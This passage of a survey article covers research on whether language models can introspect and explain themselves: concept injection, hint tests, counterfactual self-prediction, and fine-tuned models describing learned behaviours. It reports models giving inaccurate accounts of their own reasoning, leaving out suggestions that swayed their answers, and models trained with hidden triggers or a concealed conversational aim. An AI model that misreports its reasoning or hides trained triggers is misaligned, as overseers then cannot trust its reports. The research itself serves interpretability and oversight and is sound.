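| Llama-3.1-70B | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B without this training | 40.1 | 43.3 |

Llama-3.1-8B explained itself better than Qwen3-8B explained it, and on whole activations it did far better than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. But its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, explained it just as well. The advantage therefore seems to come from representing information in the same way as the model being explained, which a closely related model can also do. Llama-3.1-70B's results also suggest this, since it scored only 63.9 on features until the researchers fitted a translation between its activations and those of Llama-3.1-8B.

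A company could still use this, for example by having one model explain the next version. But it falls short of a model detecting what it is doing as it works, because the researchers took each feature from a fixed copy of the target and gave it to the explainer.

Another dispute is about what the outsider may read. *Temperature* is a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each next word. At a low temperature the model nearly always picks the most probable word, and at a high one it picks unlikely words more often. Comsa and Shanahan reported in 2025 that a model could correctly identify its own temperature after writing a sentence. Song and co-authors replied in a second paper that year, which *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) summarises. They found that, whatever the real setting was, the model generally guessed a high temperature when the prompt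 asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when it asked for a "factual" sentence. A different model that read the same prompt and sentence could estimate the temperature just as accurately.

Part of this disagreement is about how to define introspection. Temperature affects the text a model writes, and the model can use that text to guess the temperature, so the setting can be a cause of the report even though anyone could read the same text. This counts as introspection under a looser definition, but a stricter one also requires privileged access, meaning information that an outside reader doesn't have. The stricter definition is more useful for someone deciding whether to ask a model about itself, because they don't need to ask if they can get the same answer from the text.

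### Injecting a concept

Comparisons with outsiders don't show which internal state a report depends on. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested this more directly by changing a state and checking whether the report changed. Lindsey calls this method *concept injection*.

A model processes text in a series of layers, and its activations at each layer form a long list of numbers. To find a pattern for "bread", Lindsey recorded the activations after the request "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then added the result to the activations while the model was handling an unrelated text. With v for the pattern, h for the normal activations and α for the chosen strength,

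v = a(bread) − a(average of other words)

h′ = h + α · v.

Researchers told the model in a prompt that they might inject a thought into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what the thought was about. The yes-or-no answer matters most because the model could name the thought without having detected it. If an injection makes the word "bread" more probable, a model that has begun a sentence with "I am thinking about" will tend to finish it with "bread". But to answer yes when there is an injection and no when there isn't, the model needs some signal that its state is unusual.

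Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and correctly named an injected concept in about 20% of trials when Lindsey used the best injection strength and a layer about two thirds of the way through the network. Opus 4 did similarly well. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before writing the concept word, so it couldn't have inferred the injection from its own output. None of the released Claude models reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection. Lindsey also injected the same patterns during unrelated questions whose answer was no, and the models did not say yes any more often.

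Models still failed most of the time. With "ocean" injected, Opus 4.1 wrote that it detected nothing and that "The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." At higher strengths, the injected concept could dominate the response, and a model given "dust" claimed to see a speck of it. Success also depended on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, its responses suggested awareness of the injection in 2 of 50 trials.

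Even the successful answers include claims the experiment can't support. After an injection of the concept "constellations", Opus 4.1 named it correctly but also described Orion and the Big Dipper appearing vividly. The correct name is no reason to believe these other details, which Lindsey warns may be confabulated.

Lindsey also ran an experiment closer to a normal conversation. Developers can *prefill* a model's reply by writing part of it themselves. He put the word "bread" into a reply where it made no sense and then asked the model about it. Opus 4.1 described the word as an accident. But when he also injected the pattern for bread into the activations from before the reply, the model described the word as intentional.

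The visible text was the same in both cases, so the model's answer must have depended on its earlier activations. This is evidence against what Claude told one of Piper's readers, that it keeps no memory of its state while acting. But the experiment also produced a false report, because the model hadn't chosen the word in either case. A report can accurately reflect an internal trace and still be wrong because the trace is misleading.

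### Detecting a disturbance without identifying it

Lindsey's measure of success combines noticing an injection with naming it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) measured the two separately in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, using 821 concepts and two of the largest open models. At the best layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent answers and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither model named the right concept in more than 14% of coherent answers at any layer.

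Neither model gave a false alarm, but only 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama had no injection. The results are therefore compatible with true false-alarm rates of up to about 10% for Qwen and 6% for Llama.

Qwen named a specific wrong concept 4,733 times, and 75% of those guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most frequent mistake. The wrong guesses were generally common, concrete and pleasant things, unrelated in meaning to the injected concepts. If the models had partial access to the content, one would expect an injected "orchestra" to produce guesses like "violin".

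The model seems to name the concept correctly because the injection makes it more likely to talk about that concept anyway. When the researchers stopped injecting at the end of the question, so that nothing pushed the model towards the word as it answered, it named the concept correctly far less often. In another variant, they replaced the model's earlier "Ok" with the injected word. This raised Qwen's rate of correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4.

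*Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember* (2026) shows how easily models can name an injected concept when the experimenter begins their answer for them with a statement that yes, they detected a thought about a word. Two models built on the Mamba design ranked the injected concept as the most likely next word, one for 49 of 101 concepts and the other for 93 of 99. As the paper acknowledges, this does not establish that the models would have noticed the injection on their own.

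The detection results are also hard to interpret, because an injection can make a model readier to agree to strange claims. At many layers, the models in Lederman and Mahowald's experiment were as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as that they had. Even at one of the better settings, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that it detected Donald Trump injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than either, so the models probably do detect some injections at the better settings, but the headline rates include an unknown share of answers that came from this readiness to agree.

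*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (Macar, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traced how Google's Gemma 3 27B detects an injected concept. A group of features late in the network, called *gates*, pushes the answer towards "No" by default. Hundreds of thousands of earlier features each respond weakly to some kind of disturbance and suppress the gates. If enough of them are active, the model can answer "Yes". When the researchers set the top gates back to the values they have without an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. Naming the concept relied on largely different mechanisms in later layers.

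This circuit came from post-training. The pretrained version of Gemma reported an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. In another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, reliable detection first appeared after preference training, which uses pairs of answers to make the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Supervised training on the better answers alone didn't produce it. The subject matter of the pairs hardly mattered, so the model didn't need training on injections specifically.

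Post-training also seems to suppress reports of injected concepts. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that drives refusals raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. Adding a single trained vector raised detection of new concepts by about 75 percentage points, with no false alarms. A model that answers "no" to a question about its internal state may therefore be giving a trained default answer, even when the network contains evidence to the contrary.

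### What a "yes" refers to

In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my activations" and "something is odd" are true in exactly the same cases. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) separated the two by adding trials in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with some concept, which is odd but doesn't directly alter the activations.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B, which had both passed a version of Lindsey's test, frequently reported manipulated prompts as injections. They did no better when "manipulated prompt" was added as a third possible answer. Llama performed near chance and mostly chose the injection answer, while Qwen tended to say that nothing had happened. The researchers couldn't repeat the test on Lindsey's Claude models because they had no access to the activations.

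This result limits what we can conclude from a detection more than it refutes the detection. An instruction to be obsessed with bread presumably puts the network in an unusual state, so a model that detects this state has detected something real. But that isn't enough evidence for its claim that somebody interfered with its activations.

Singh and colleagues also set a stricter condition for introspection, requiring both privileged access and a report that comes from a representation *about* another internal state. A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever the activations exceed a certain size could be very accurate without meeting this condition. Self-simulation also fails it, although it gives privileged access. A user who only wants reliable alarms might not care, but such an alarm gives no reason to expect that the model can report on anything else.

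Some earlier positive results do not meet even the first condition. In one line of research, models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations. Singh and colleagues matched the models' accuracy with simple classifiers that saw only the input words. The labels mostly reflected what the sentences meant, such as whether an action was moral.

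Researchers had claimed, based on related experiments, that models can control their activations on request. Aoki and colleagues tested four open models, asking each to raise a score computed from its activations. Each model repeated one fixed sentence for 50 turns, so the text gave no clue to what the score measured. The models showed no consistent control.

How hard a disturbance is to find also matters. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had OLMo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, altered the activations for one of them, and asked the model which sentence was affected. They compared its answers with those of a probe trained on its activations. Early in pretraining, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model did no better than chance. By the end of pretraining, the model was right 89.6% of the time, but only 37.7% when the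 researchers made the change a few layers later.

Even in an untrained network with random weights, the probe found the altered sentence 37.2% of the time, compared with 11% for guessing. The injected pattern was four times as large as a typical activation. A model that correctly reports such a pattern has reported a fact about its internals, but one that is unusually easy to detect. Following its own reasoning could be much harder.

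### Reports about ordinary states

An injected concept never occurs in normal use. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau, 2026) studied a model's learned preferences, which are closer to an ordinary internal state. The researchers trained Qwen3 32B to choose products for 100 fictional characters, each with random weights for five attributes. For example, Gregor Samsa might care a lot about the noise of a washing machine and little about its price. The training data contained only choices. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the model to state the weights as numbers. The model could not work these out from common sense, because the weights were random.

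A model can act on a preference long before it can report it. Early in training, the model's choices already followed the intended weights well (a correlation of 0.82), but the weights it stated hardly matched its choices (0.25). After three times as much training, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although the model was never trained to describe its preferences.

Atkinson and colleagues then compared the insides of 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in the accuracy of their reports. In both the accurate and inaccurate models, reporting relied most on components around layer 38. Choosing relied most on those same components in the accurate models, but on layer 49 in the inaccurate ones. The researchers suspect that a model can report a preference only if it is represented early enough in the network for the parts that produce words to use it. In support of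 this, a 14-billion-weight model that normally could not report its preferences became much better at reporting them when they trained only its earlier layers.

This is better evidence of introspection than an injection can give, because it links an accurate report and the behaviour to the same internal source. But it covers only one narrow kind of preference, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to make the choices without learning to report them. After training, the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions reported weights that were somewhat opposite to their choices.

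Researchers can also train models to report on themselves. Some models route each piece of text to a few of many small sub-networks, called experts. In *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, Geiping (2026) asks such models which expert a given layer ranked highest for a given word. For one of these models, a guess would be right once in 256 times, and anyone with access to the computation can check the answer. Geiping reports that models can learn to answer questions like this without losing other abilities. Because this training gives a model a new way to report on itself, the results are little help in judging how far to trust a model that has never had it.

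### From current activations to abilities

None of these experiments had a model rate how good it is at a task. Kadavath and colleagues' early work on P(IK) came closer, because it also compared how well models predicted their own knowledge with how well they predicted another model's. Binder and colleagues describe those results, from models at about the level of GPT-3, as mixed but generally positive. No comparable study exists yet for long programming tasks, where forecasts matter most and are often poor.

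Introspection probably tells a model less about its abilities than about a concept injected into its activations. When a researcher injects "bread", the pattern is in the activations when the model is asked about it. Whether the model would fix a software bug in forty steps is not stored there in the same way, because it depends on how the model would respond to code and error messages that do not exist yet. Current activations can offer clues, such as whether a name is familiar. A model could also preview a short answer through self-simulation, but this fails for anything as long as a film review.

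Models also miss lasting changes to their own abilities. Operators often save memory by *quantizing* a model, or storing each weight with less precision, which can make it perform worse. In *Anosognosia in LLMs*, named after a condition in which patients don't recognise their own impairment, Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (2026) asked quantized versions of four open models whether they had an anomaly, whether they were quantized, and how precise their weights were. With 8 bits per weight instead of 16, the models answered about the same as the intact ones. With 4 bits, their answers sometimes changed, but not consistently in the right direction. Showing the models samples of their own writing didn't help.

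A probe could tell the 16-, 8- and 4-bit versions apart almost perfectly from activations early in the network, so information about precision was available inside the model. From the finished text, the probe was right less than 40% of the time, when guessing would give 33%. Izawa and colleagues then trained a model to report its own precision. It succeeded on the types of quantization in its training but failed on others, which suggests that it had learned to label the marks left by particular types without learning to recognise that it was impaired.

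It is even harder for a model to determine how it acquired an ability, because different training histories can produce weights that behave in much the same way. A model that could read its activations perfectly might discover that it recognises Kelsey Piper's style but still be unable to tell which texts it learned this from.

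## Does a model's account of how it does a task match what it did?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, to add 36 and 59, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got the answer, it described the method that schools teach: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the model's computation and found that it had used a different method. The model's explanation is one of the few process claims that anyone has compared in detail with the computation it describes.

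### Two routes to 95

Haiku gave its answer without writing out any working, so the whole calculation took place in its activations. The researchers found two main paths that ran in parallel:

- One path estimated the size of the sum. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activated features for a total of roughly 92.
- The other path dealt only with the last digits. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activated one that works like an entry in an addition table, for sums ending in 5.

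Later layers combined the two results to get a single answer. If the first path narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, for example, then 95 is the only number in that range that ends in 5. This works without carrying a 1 from the units to the tens, because the rough estimate uses the size of the whole numbers and so already includes whatever a carry would add.

Haiku's account is partly right, since the model does use a memorised fact about 6 and 9. But the account leaves out the rough estimate and includes a carrying step that the researchers did not find. They suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but developed its own way of adding because training rewarded the right answer, however the model reached it. If so, Haiku would probably describe carrying whatever method it had used.

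To trace the computation, the researchers first built a substitute for part of the network, made of features that people can interpret more easily than the original components. They then calculated how strongly each active feature contributed to later features and to the answer, which gave them a map of one computation, called an *attribution graph*. Because the graph describes the substitute, it could be wrong about the original model. They therefore treated it as a hypothesis and tested it by suppressing or strengthening features in the original model and checking whether the output changed as predicted.

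The maps are incomplete. The substitute doesn't reproduce the original exactly, and the method doesn't explain why the model draws on particular earlier words at each step. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so their published examples are the successes. In its summary of the research, Anthropic claims only to shed light on "a part of what happens". Haiku could therefore have done some carrying in the part that the map misses. Even then, its account wouldn't match what it did, because the account leaves out the rough estimate.

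The result also applies only to answers given without written working. If a model writes out the columns and the carried 1 before it answers, its answer may depend on those steps, and the schoolbook account could then be correct.

### Suggestions that go unmentioned

Tracing a model's computation requires access to its internals and a lot of skilled work. The *hint test* requires neither. A researcher asks a question with and without a suggested answer and, if the suggestion changes the model's answer, checks whether the model's explanation mentions this. Miles Turpin and colleagues made this approach well known in 2023. In one experiment, they arranged the example questions in the prompt so that the correct option in each was (A). The models of the time then chose (A) more often, but their written reasoning almost never mentioned the pattern.

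Much newer models still fail the test. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, gave eleven frontier models 1,708 questions about trivia and common misconceptions, with suggestions such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure." They told each model to end with a line naming any supplied information its answer depended on, or "none" if it had answered from its own knowledge.

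To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, they asked the same question four more times without it. Let c be the number of those four answers that matched the suggestion. They counted the suggestion as

- influential if the model gave the suggested answer when it saw the suggestion, and c was 0 or 1;
- non-influential if the model gave some other answer, or c was 3 or 4.

They left out cases where the model gave the suggested answer and c was 2. A model can then make two kinds of mistake. It can fail to credit a suggestion that mattered, or credit one that didn't. *Balanced accuracy* takes both into account:

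½ × (share of influential suggestions credited + share of non-influential suggestions not credited).

A model that always credits the user scores 0.5, as does one that never does. These are the results for seven of the eleven models:

| Model | Credited when influential | Credited when non-influential | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 71% | 65% | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | 55% | 23% | 0.66 |
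| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31% | 7% | 0.62 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 17% | 4% | 0.56 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10% | 2% | 0.54 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8% | 1% | 0.53 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1% | 0% | 0.50 |

Nine of the eleven models credited an influential suggestion in only 1–31% of cases. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.5 did so more often, but they also credited many suggestions that had made no difference. GPT-5 mini credited the user seven times as often as Opus 5.5 did, but its statements were hardly more informative.

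These models seldom gave in to a suggestion. Even on the questions about misconceptions, only 3.1–11.8% of wrong suggestions were influential, and the figure for Opus 5.5 rests on 126 cases. The test also can't distinguish a model that deferred to the user from one that recalled a fact it had learned with the help of the suggestion. In the second case, "I answered from my own knowledge" would be half true, but it would still mislead a user who took the answer as independent confirmation of their guess.

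Whether a model credits a source also depends on the kind of source. Gemini 3.1 Pro credited 8% of the user suggestions that influenced its answers, but 92% of the influential answers from an answer key in its instructions. GPT-5 credited the key in none of the eight cases where the key influenced its answer. This looks more like a habit of mentioning certain kinds of source than a general ability to report what changed the answer, although some of these results rest on very few cases.

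### Reasoning text and final answers

Zhou and colleagues tested whether a model that acknowledges a suggestion in its hidden reasoning also tells the user. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples that included hidden reasoning. Whenever a suggestion had mattered, that reasoning contained a sentence admitting its influence.

In its reasoning, the trained model acknowledged 80% of influential suggestions and wrongly acknowledged 32% of the others, for a balanced accuracy of 0.74. In its final statements, it credited none of the influential suggestions and scored 0.50. The researchers got the same result when they excluded the final statement from training, so they had not simply taught the model to write "none" there. The experiment covers one small model and one kind of training, so it doesn't show that the frontier models in the table recognise an influence in their reasoning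 and then leave it out of their answers.

Training the final statement directly worked much better. The researchers kept the model's own reasoning and answers and rewrote only the last line to match what had happened when they removed the information. Qwen3-8B's balanced accuracy rose from 0.49 to 0.86. That is less impressive than it sounds, because crediting the suggestion whenever the answer agrees with it scores between 0.76 and 0.89 and requires no knowledge of the model. This rule can't distinguish between answers that all agree with the suggestion, but on those answers the trained model still scored 0.74–0.80, compared with about 0.5 before training.

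The skill was also narrow. When the training covered only suggestions from users, the model got worse at crediting the output of a search tool, and its score fell from 0.72 to 0.53. It had learned to write either "your suggested answer" or "none", and neither was right for a search result. Training on four kinds of source fixed this, and the improvement partly carried over to new kinds, but the score hardly improved for notes in the system prompt, where a developer's instructions go.

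### Causes that nobody planted

In a hint test, the researcher knows where to look for the cause of an answer, but a user who wonders why a model made a strange mistake usually doesn't. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes CHIVE, a system built to find such causes. It collects 30 responses from a model to each of many real user prompts, and a second model looks through them for surprising behaviour. The second model then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, collects new responses to each version and measures how often the behaviour still occurs. A separate judge checks whether these experiments support the second model's explanation.

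In one case, a user asked Google's Gemma 3 27B to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random fraction between 0 and 1, multiplies it by "max", rounds down and adds "min", so randomNum(10, 2) can return any whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses, claiming in one that the result would lie between 2 and 9. It usually worked through the individual steps correctly, then contradicted them in its summary.

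The investigator suspected the names, since "max" suggests an upper limit but is really a multiplier. The experiments supported this:

| Change to the prompt | Wrong range |
|---|---|
| None | 87% |
| Rename both parameters "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Rename only "max" | 17% |
| Rename only "min" | 7% |
| Rename them "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Remove the surrounding script | 93% |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% |

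The table also shows why a single edit is often too little to identify the cause of an error. Renaming either "max" or "min" alone nearly removes the error, so the mistake depends on the pair. Testing only one of these edits might have suggested that a single word was to blame. The edits that hardly changed anything rule out the surrounding script as the cause and show that an explicit comment is not enough to correct the error.

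CHIVE also found cases where a model's written reasoning gave the wrong cause. A user asked Qwen3-8B to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and its reasoning mentioned that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did much the same when they preferred the stockings on the right and talked about quality. Fame may have played some part in the model's choice, since the test didn't show whether it would have picked an obscure show from the top of the list. But position had the larger influence, and an explanation that mentions only fame leaves it out.

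In other cases, the reasoning omits the decision. One user asked for an alternate history in which Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". Qwen3-8B wrote about a peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses, and in 27 of them the reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. When a fictional name replaced Wilson's, the character sought peace in 3 of 30 responses. The model apparently followed its knowledge of the real Wilson instead of the request, and a reader could not have learned this from its reasoning.

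### Would a change to the prompt change the answer?

An explanation of a mistake implies a prediction. If the parameter names misled Gemma, renaming them should help. Researchers can therefore test a model's understanding of its own behaviour by asking it about such changes.

Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built nine tests of this kind and ran them on 18 models. In one example, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro both gave the correct answer, 623, to a school mathematics problem. Adding a short misleading statement to the problem changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten attempts by GPT-5.5 and all ten by Gemini. Both models answered no when asked whether the addition would change their answer.

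Claude Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake about code. When asked for a function that finds the largest number in a list, it wrote an explicit loop in two of five attempts. When the researchers also asked for three extra variables named "for_", "while_" and "range_", it wrote a loop in all five. Opus had predicted no change because it could create the variables without using a loop. It was right about what the request required, but this didn't establish what it would do.

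Raw accuracy on such questions can be misleading. If an edit changes a model's answer in only 5% of cases, the model can be right 95% of the time by always predicting no change. Zeng and colleagues therefore subtract the score of a simple predictor that knows only the overall frequencies:

skill = model's score − simple predictor's score.

A skill of 0 means the model's predictions contain no useful information about individual cases. The most capable models did not consistently score highest. Some small and mid-sized models had more skill than several stronger ones at predicting whether an edit would change the answer.

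In a harder version, the model has to find the change itself. Suppose a model judges that a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease, and a doctor asks what would have led it to judge the risk low. If the model's judgment changes at 110, "a pressure of 80" is correct but not very informative, and "a pressure of 130" is wrong. A good answer is *valid*, meaning that the change does alter the judgment, and *minimal*, meaning that no smaller change would. To meet both conditions, the model has to locate its own *decision boundary*, the line between the cases it judges one way and those it judges the other.

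Harry Mayne and colleagues tested this on seven models in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025). They used three tables with only a few variables, so that they could run a model on every combination and map where its judgment changed. When asked for a change that would alter the judgment, the models nearly always gave a valid one, but it was often far larger than necessary. When asked for the smallest such change, they usually gave one that was too small to alter the judgment. The models' reasoning showed no attempt to work out how they would judge the new case, and telling them to do so made hardly any difference.

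Models can have difficulty naming even one word that influenced their answer. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, asked an older 7-billion-weight model which word had most influenced its verdict on the sentiment of a short text. Blanking out the word it named changed the verdict in about 12% of cases. Many verdicts don't depend on any single word, however. When the researchers tested each word in turn, blanking out the most influential one changed the verdict only 34% of the time. Training the model on words found this way raised the rate for the words it named to 30%.

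### Training on counterfactual questions

Karvonen and colleagues tried something similar with CHIVE's much more varied experiments. They showed a model one of its own conversations and asked a yes-or-no question, such as whether renaming the parameters would change its description of the function. They determined the correct answer by making the edit and checking the result. They trained Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 of these questions and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. The larger model had investigated itself, so it could not have been learning from a more capable investigator.

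They then tested both models on hints, which the training had not targeted. In one test, the user gave an opinion about whether someone had behaved badly. In the other, the prompt contained a clue to a multiple-choice question. The model's answer always agreed with the hint, and they asked the model whether removing the hint would have changed its answer. The first figure in each cell is how often the model said yes when the hint had changed its answer, and the second is how often it said yes when the hint had not.

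| Model and test | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 as an outside reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, opinions | 100% / 100% | 82% / 9% | 67% / 12% |
| Qwen3-8B, multiple choice | 99% / 99% | 83% / 53% | 75% / 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, opinions | 0% / 0% | 11% / 0% | 32% / 3% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, multiple choice | 19% / 1% | 45% / 1% | 62% / 3% |

Before training, the small model almost always answered yes and the large one almost always answered no. Training made both models' answers more informative. The large model still answered yes too rarely, but its underlying probabilities ranked the cases better than its answers suggest. On new CHIVE investigations, both trained models ranked the edits about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same conversations.

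Anyone who can describe an edit can also try it, so a model would be more useful if it could name a cause that nobody had thought of. Karvonen and colleagues trained the same models to write full explanations based on the investigations, but the results were much weaker. In the hint tests, the large model's accuracy at naming the hint as a cause only when it had mattered rose from 0.59 to 0.68. The small model did not improve. After training, it named the user's opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 82% of those where it hadn't.

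The researchers also tested whether the trained models' explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak models but made strong ones less accurate. They had become specific and confident, with details of experiments that would supposedly confirm them, but they were often wrong.

To test whether the improvement on yes-or-no questions was due to introspection, Karvonen and colleagues repeated Binder and colleagues' comparison with an outsider. They trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 questions about Qwen's behaviour, then trained both on questions about Llama's. In both cases, the outsider predicted the target's behaviour as well as the target did. Zeng and colleagues also improved several models through training and found no consistent advantage for self-prediction. Qwen predicted Llama's behaviour better than Llama did, although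 one other pairing showed an advantage for self-prediction on one test.

However, Li, Guo and colleagues, whose work on describing features is discussed above, found an advantage on hint questions with the same Qwen and Llama models. Karvonen and colleagues do not know why the results differ. The effect may be fragile, or a model may have to learn its general tendencies before any inside information becomes useful, which would take more data when the questions are as varied as CHIVE's. So far, training seems mainly to improve a model's understanding of how a particular model behaves, and a different model can learn the same thing.

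### Is an explanation just more output?

In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024), the computer scientist Advait Sarkar argues that we should have expected these failures. A model asked to explain its output writes the explanation the same way it wrote the output, by predicting one piece of text after another. A real explanation of the mechanism would have to draw on the training data, weights or activations that produced the output. If the model can't access these while it writes the explanation, the explanation can't reflect them. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one prompt doesn't help, because the explanation is still only a continuation of the text. Sarkar calls such statements "exoplanations" because they come from outside the process they are supposed to describe.

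He thinks a model's explanations can give users arguments for and against an answer, but that users should not treat them as evidence of how the model reached it. He recalls the New York lawyers who submitted a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which answered that the cases were real.

Sarkar's argument depends on its "if" clause. E is more output, but so is any report, and its value as an explanation depends on which information shaped it. Because a model computes each new word using activations from earlier ones, traces of the process that led to O may still be available while the model writes E. Jack Lindsey's experiment with the planted word "bread" is direct evidence that such traces can affect a report. The argument therefore doesn't establish that self-explanation is impossible.

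An explanation can also be right without this kind of access if it rests on a good theory of the model's behaviour. Sarkar suggests that chatbots asked for an explanation should respond with a disclaimer that they cannot explain their own behaviour. This would discourage misplaced trust, but if a chatbot attached the disclaimer to every explanation, users could not tell from it which explanations were wrong.

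The reply to Sarkar shows only that access is possible, and there are reasons to doubt that access would be enough. Karvonen and colleagues gave Opus 4.8 three tools for reading a model's activations and asked it to predict the effects of edits to the prompt. For Gemma, Opus's AUROC was 0.814 from the conversation alone and between 0.808 and 0.812 with the tools. Descriptions from one tool, which puts activations into ordinary language, often mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the resulting behaviour, but explicitly identified one as the cause of the other for only 0.6% of the edits that really had an effect. Better tools might find more. But activations may mostly contain the intermediate results of a computation, while the connections between those results depend on the weights.

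Haiku may well have had the rough total of 92 available in its activations when the researchers asked how it had added the numbers. To give a correct account, it would have had to report that it combined this total with a last digit of 5. The rule that 6 and 9 give a last digit of 5 is stored in the weights, which a model uses for every word it writes but cannot inspect.

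## Can a model report what its training taught it?

A model cannot inspect its weights, but they shape everything it writes, including what it writes about itself. Suppose a bank *fine-tunes* a model, which means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, and the model takes a gamble in every example. Someone could then ask the model whether it likes risk, and whether this tendency came from the bank's examples, the original developer's post-training, or the pretraining text. The model could describe its disposition correctly without having any information on which to base an origin claim.

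### Describing a behaviour that training never named

Much of the research on the first question builds on *Tell me about yourself*, which Jan Betley and colleagues published in January 2025. They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, left out any description of it, and then asked the models about it. Three of their designs were:

- **Risky choices.** The model chooses between, for example, a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller reward that is certain. The answer in the training data is always the gamble.
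- **Insecure code.** The model writes programs that contain security flaws.
- **Make Me Say.** The model tries to get another player to say a particular word, without saying it first or revealing that this is the aim.

The fine-tuned models could often describe what they had learned. One trained on insecure code described the code it wrote as insecure. Models trained to make risky choices reported a preference for risk, and those trained to make safe choices reported the opposite. The second group is an important control, because without it a model that called itself a risk-taker whatever its training could seem to be reporting what it had learned.

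*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated the three designs on open models from Google and Alibaba. The researchers asked, for example, whether the model wrote secure or insecure code, or which of ten listed words it wanted the user to say. The models described the trained behaviour in 100% of answers about risk, 82% about code, and 72% and 68% for two target words in Make Me Say. The study doesn't report how often the models gave these answers before fine-tuning, so part of each figure may not be due to the training.

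Hidden triggers are harder to report. Betley and colleagues also trained models to take risks only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes tell that they had a trigger even when the prompt did not contain it, but by default they could not say what it was. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a later attempt in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*. On almost every new example, their fine-tuned models gambled when the trigger was present and played safe when it was absent, yet they were worse than the original model at reporting that they had a trigger.

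### Out-of-context reasoning

Researchers usually treat these self-descriptions as a case of *out-of-context reasoning*, in which a model uses information from its training documents to answer a prompt that neither resembles nor contains them. In an early example from 2023, Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned a model on statements that a fictional chatbot called Pangolin speaks German. When they later prompted the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although it had been trained on no examples of Pangolin doing so.

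A model can also combine clues that are insufficient individually. In another experiment that Wang and colleagues repeated, the training data gave distances and directions between "City 12345" and other cities. Identifying the city requires combining many of the distances, and a fine-tuned model could sometimes name it. A model that had seen only inputs and outputs of an unnamed function could also describe the function in words.

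When a model learns from many examples that "the assistant in these conversations takes risks" and answers questions about the assistant accordingly, it may be doing the same thing as when it works out that City 12345 is Tokyo, which nobody would call introspection.

Whether a model can report what it learned also depends on how it was fine-tuned, even when the training examples are the same. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned weights throughout the network on the city and function tasks, the model almost entirely failed to generalise, probably because changing weights in so many layers let it memorise the examples. Fine-tuning a single well-chosen layer on the same data worked much better.

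### One direction for behaviour and description

Wang and colleagues propose a simple mechanism for many of these results. They fine-tuned Google's Gemma 3 12B with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights that researchers train while leaving the original weights unchanged. At each word, the adapter adds a vector to the model's activations. This vector could vary with the text, but it nearly always lay along a single direction, even on a passage about the battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to make safe choices, the words most closely associated with that direction included "cautious" and "lowering".

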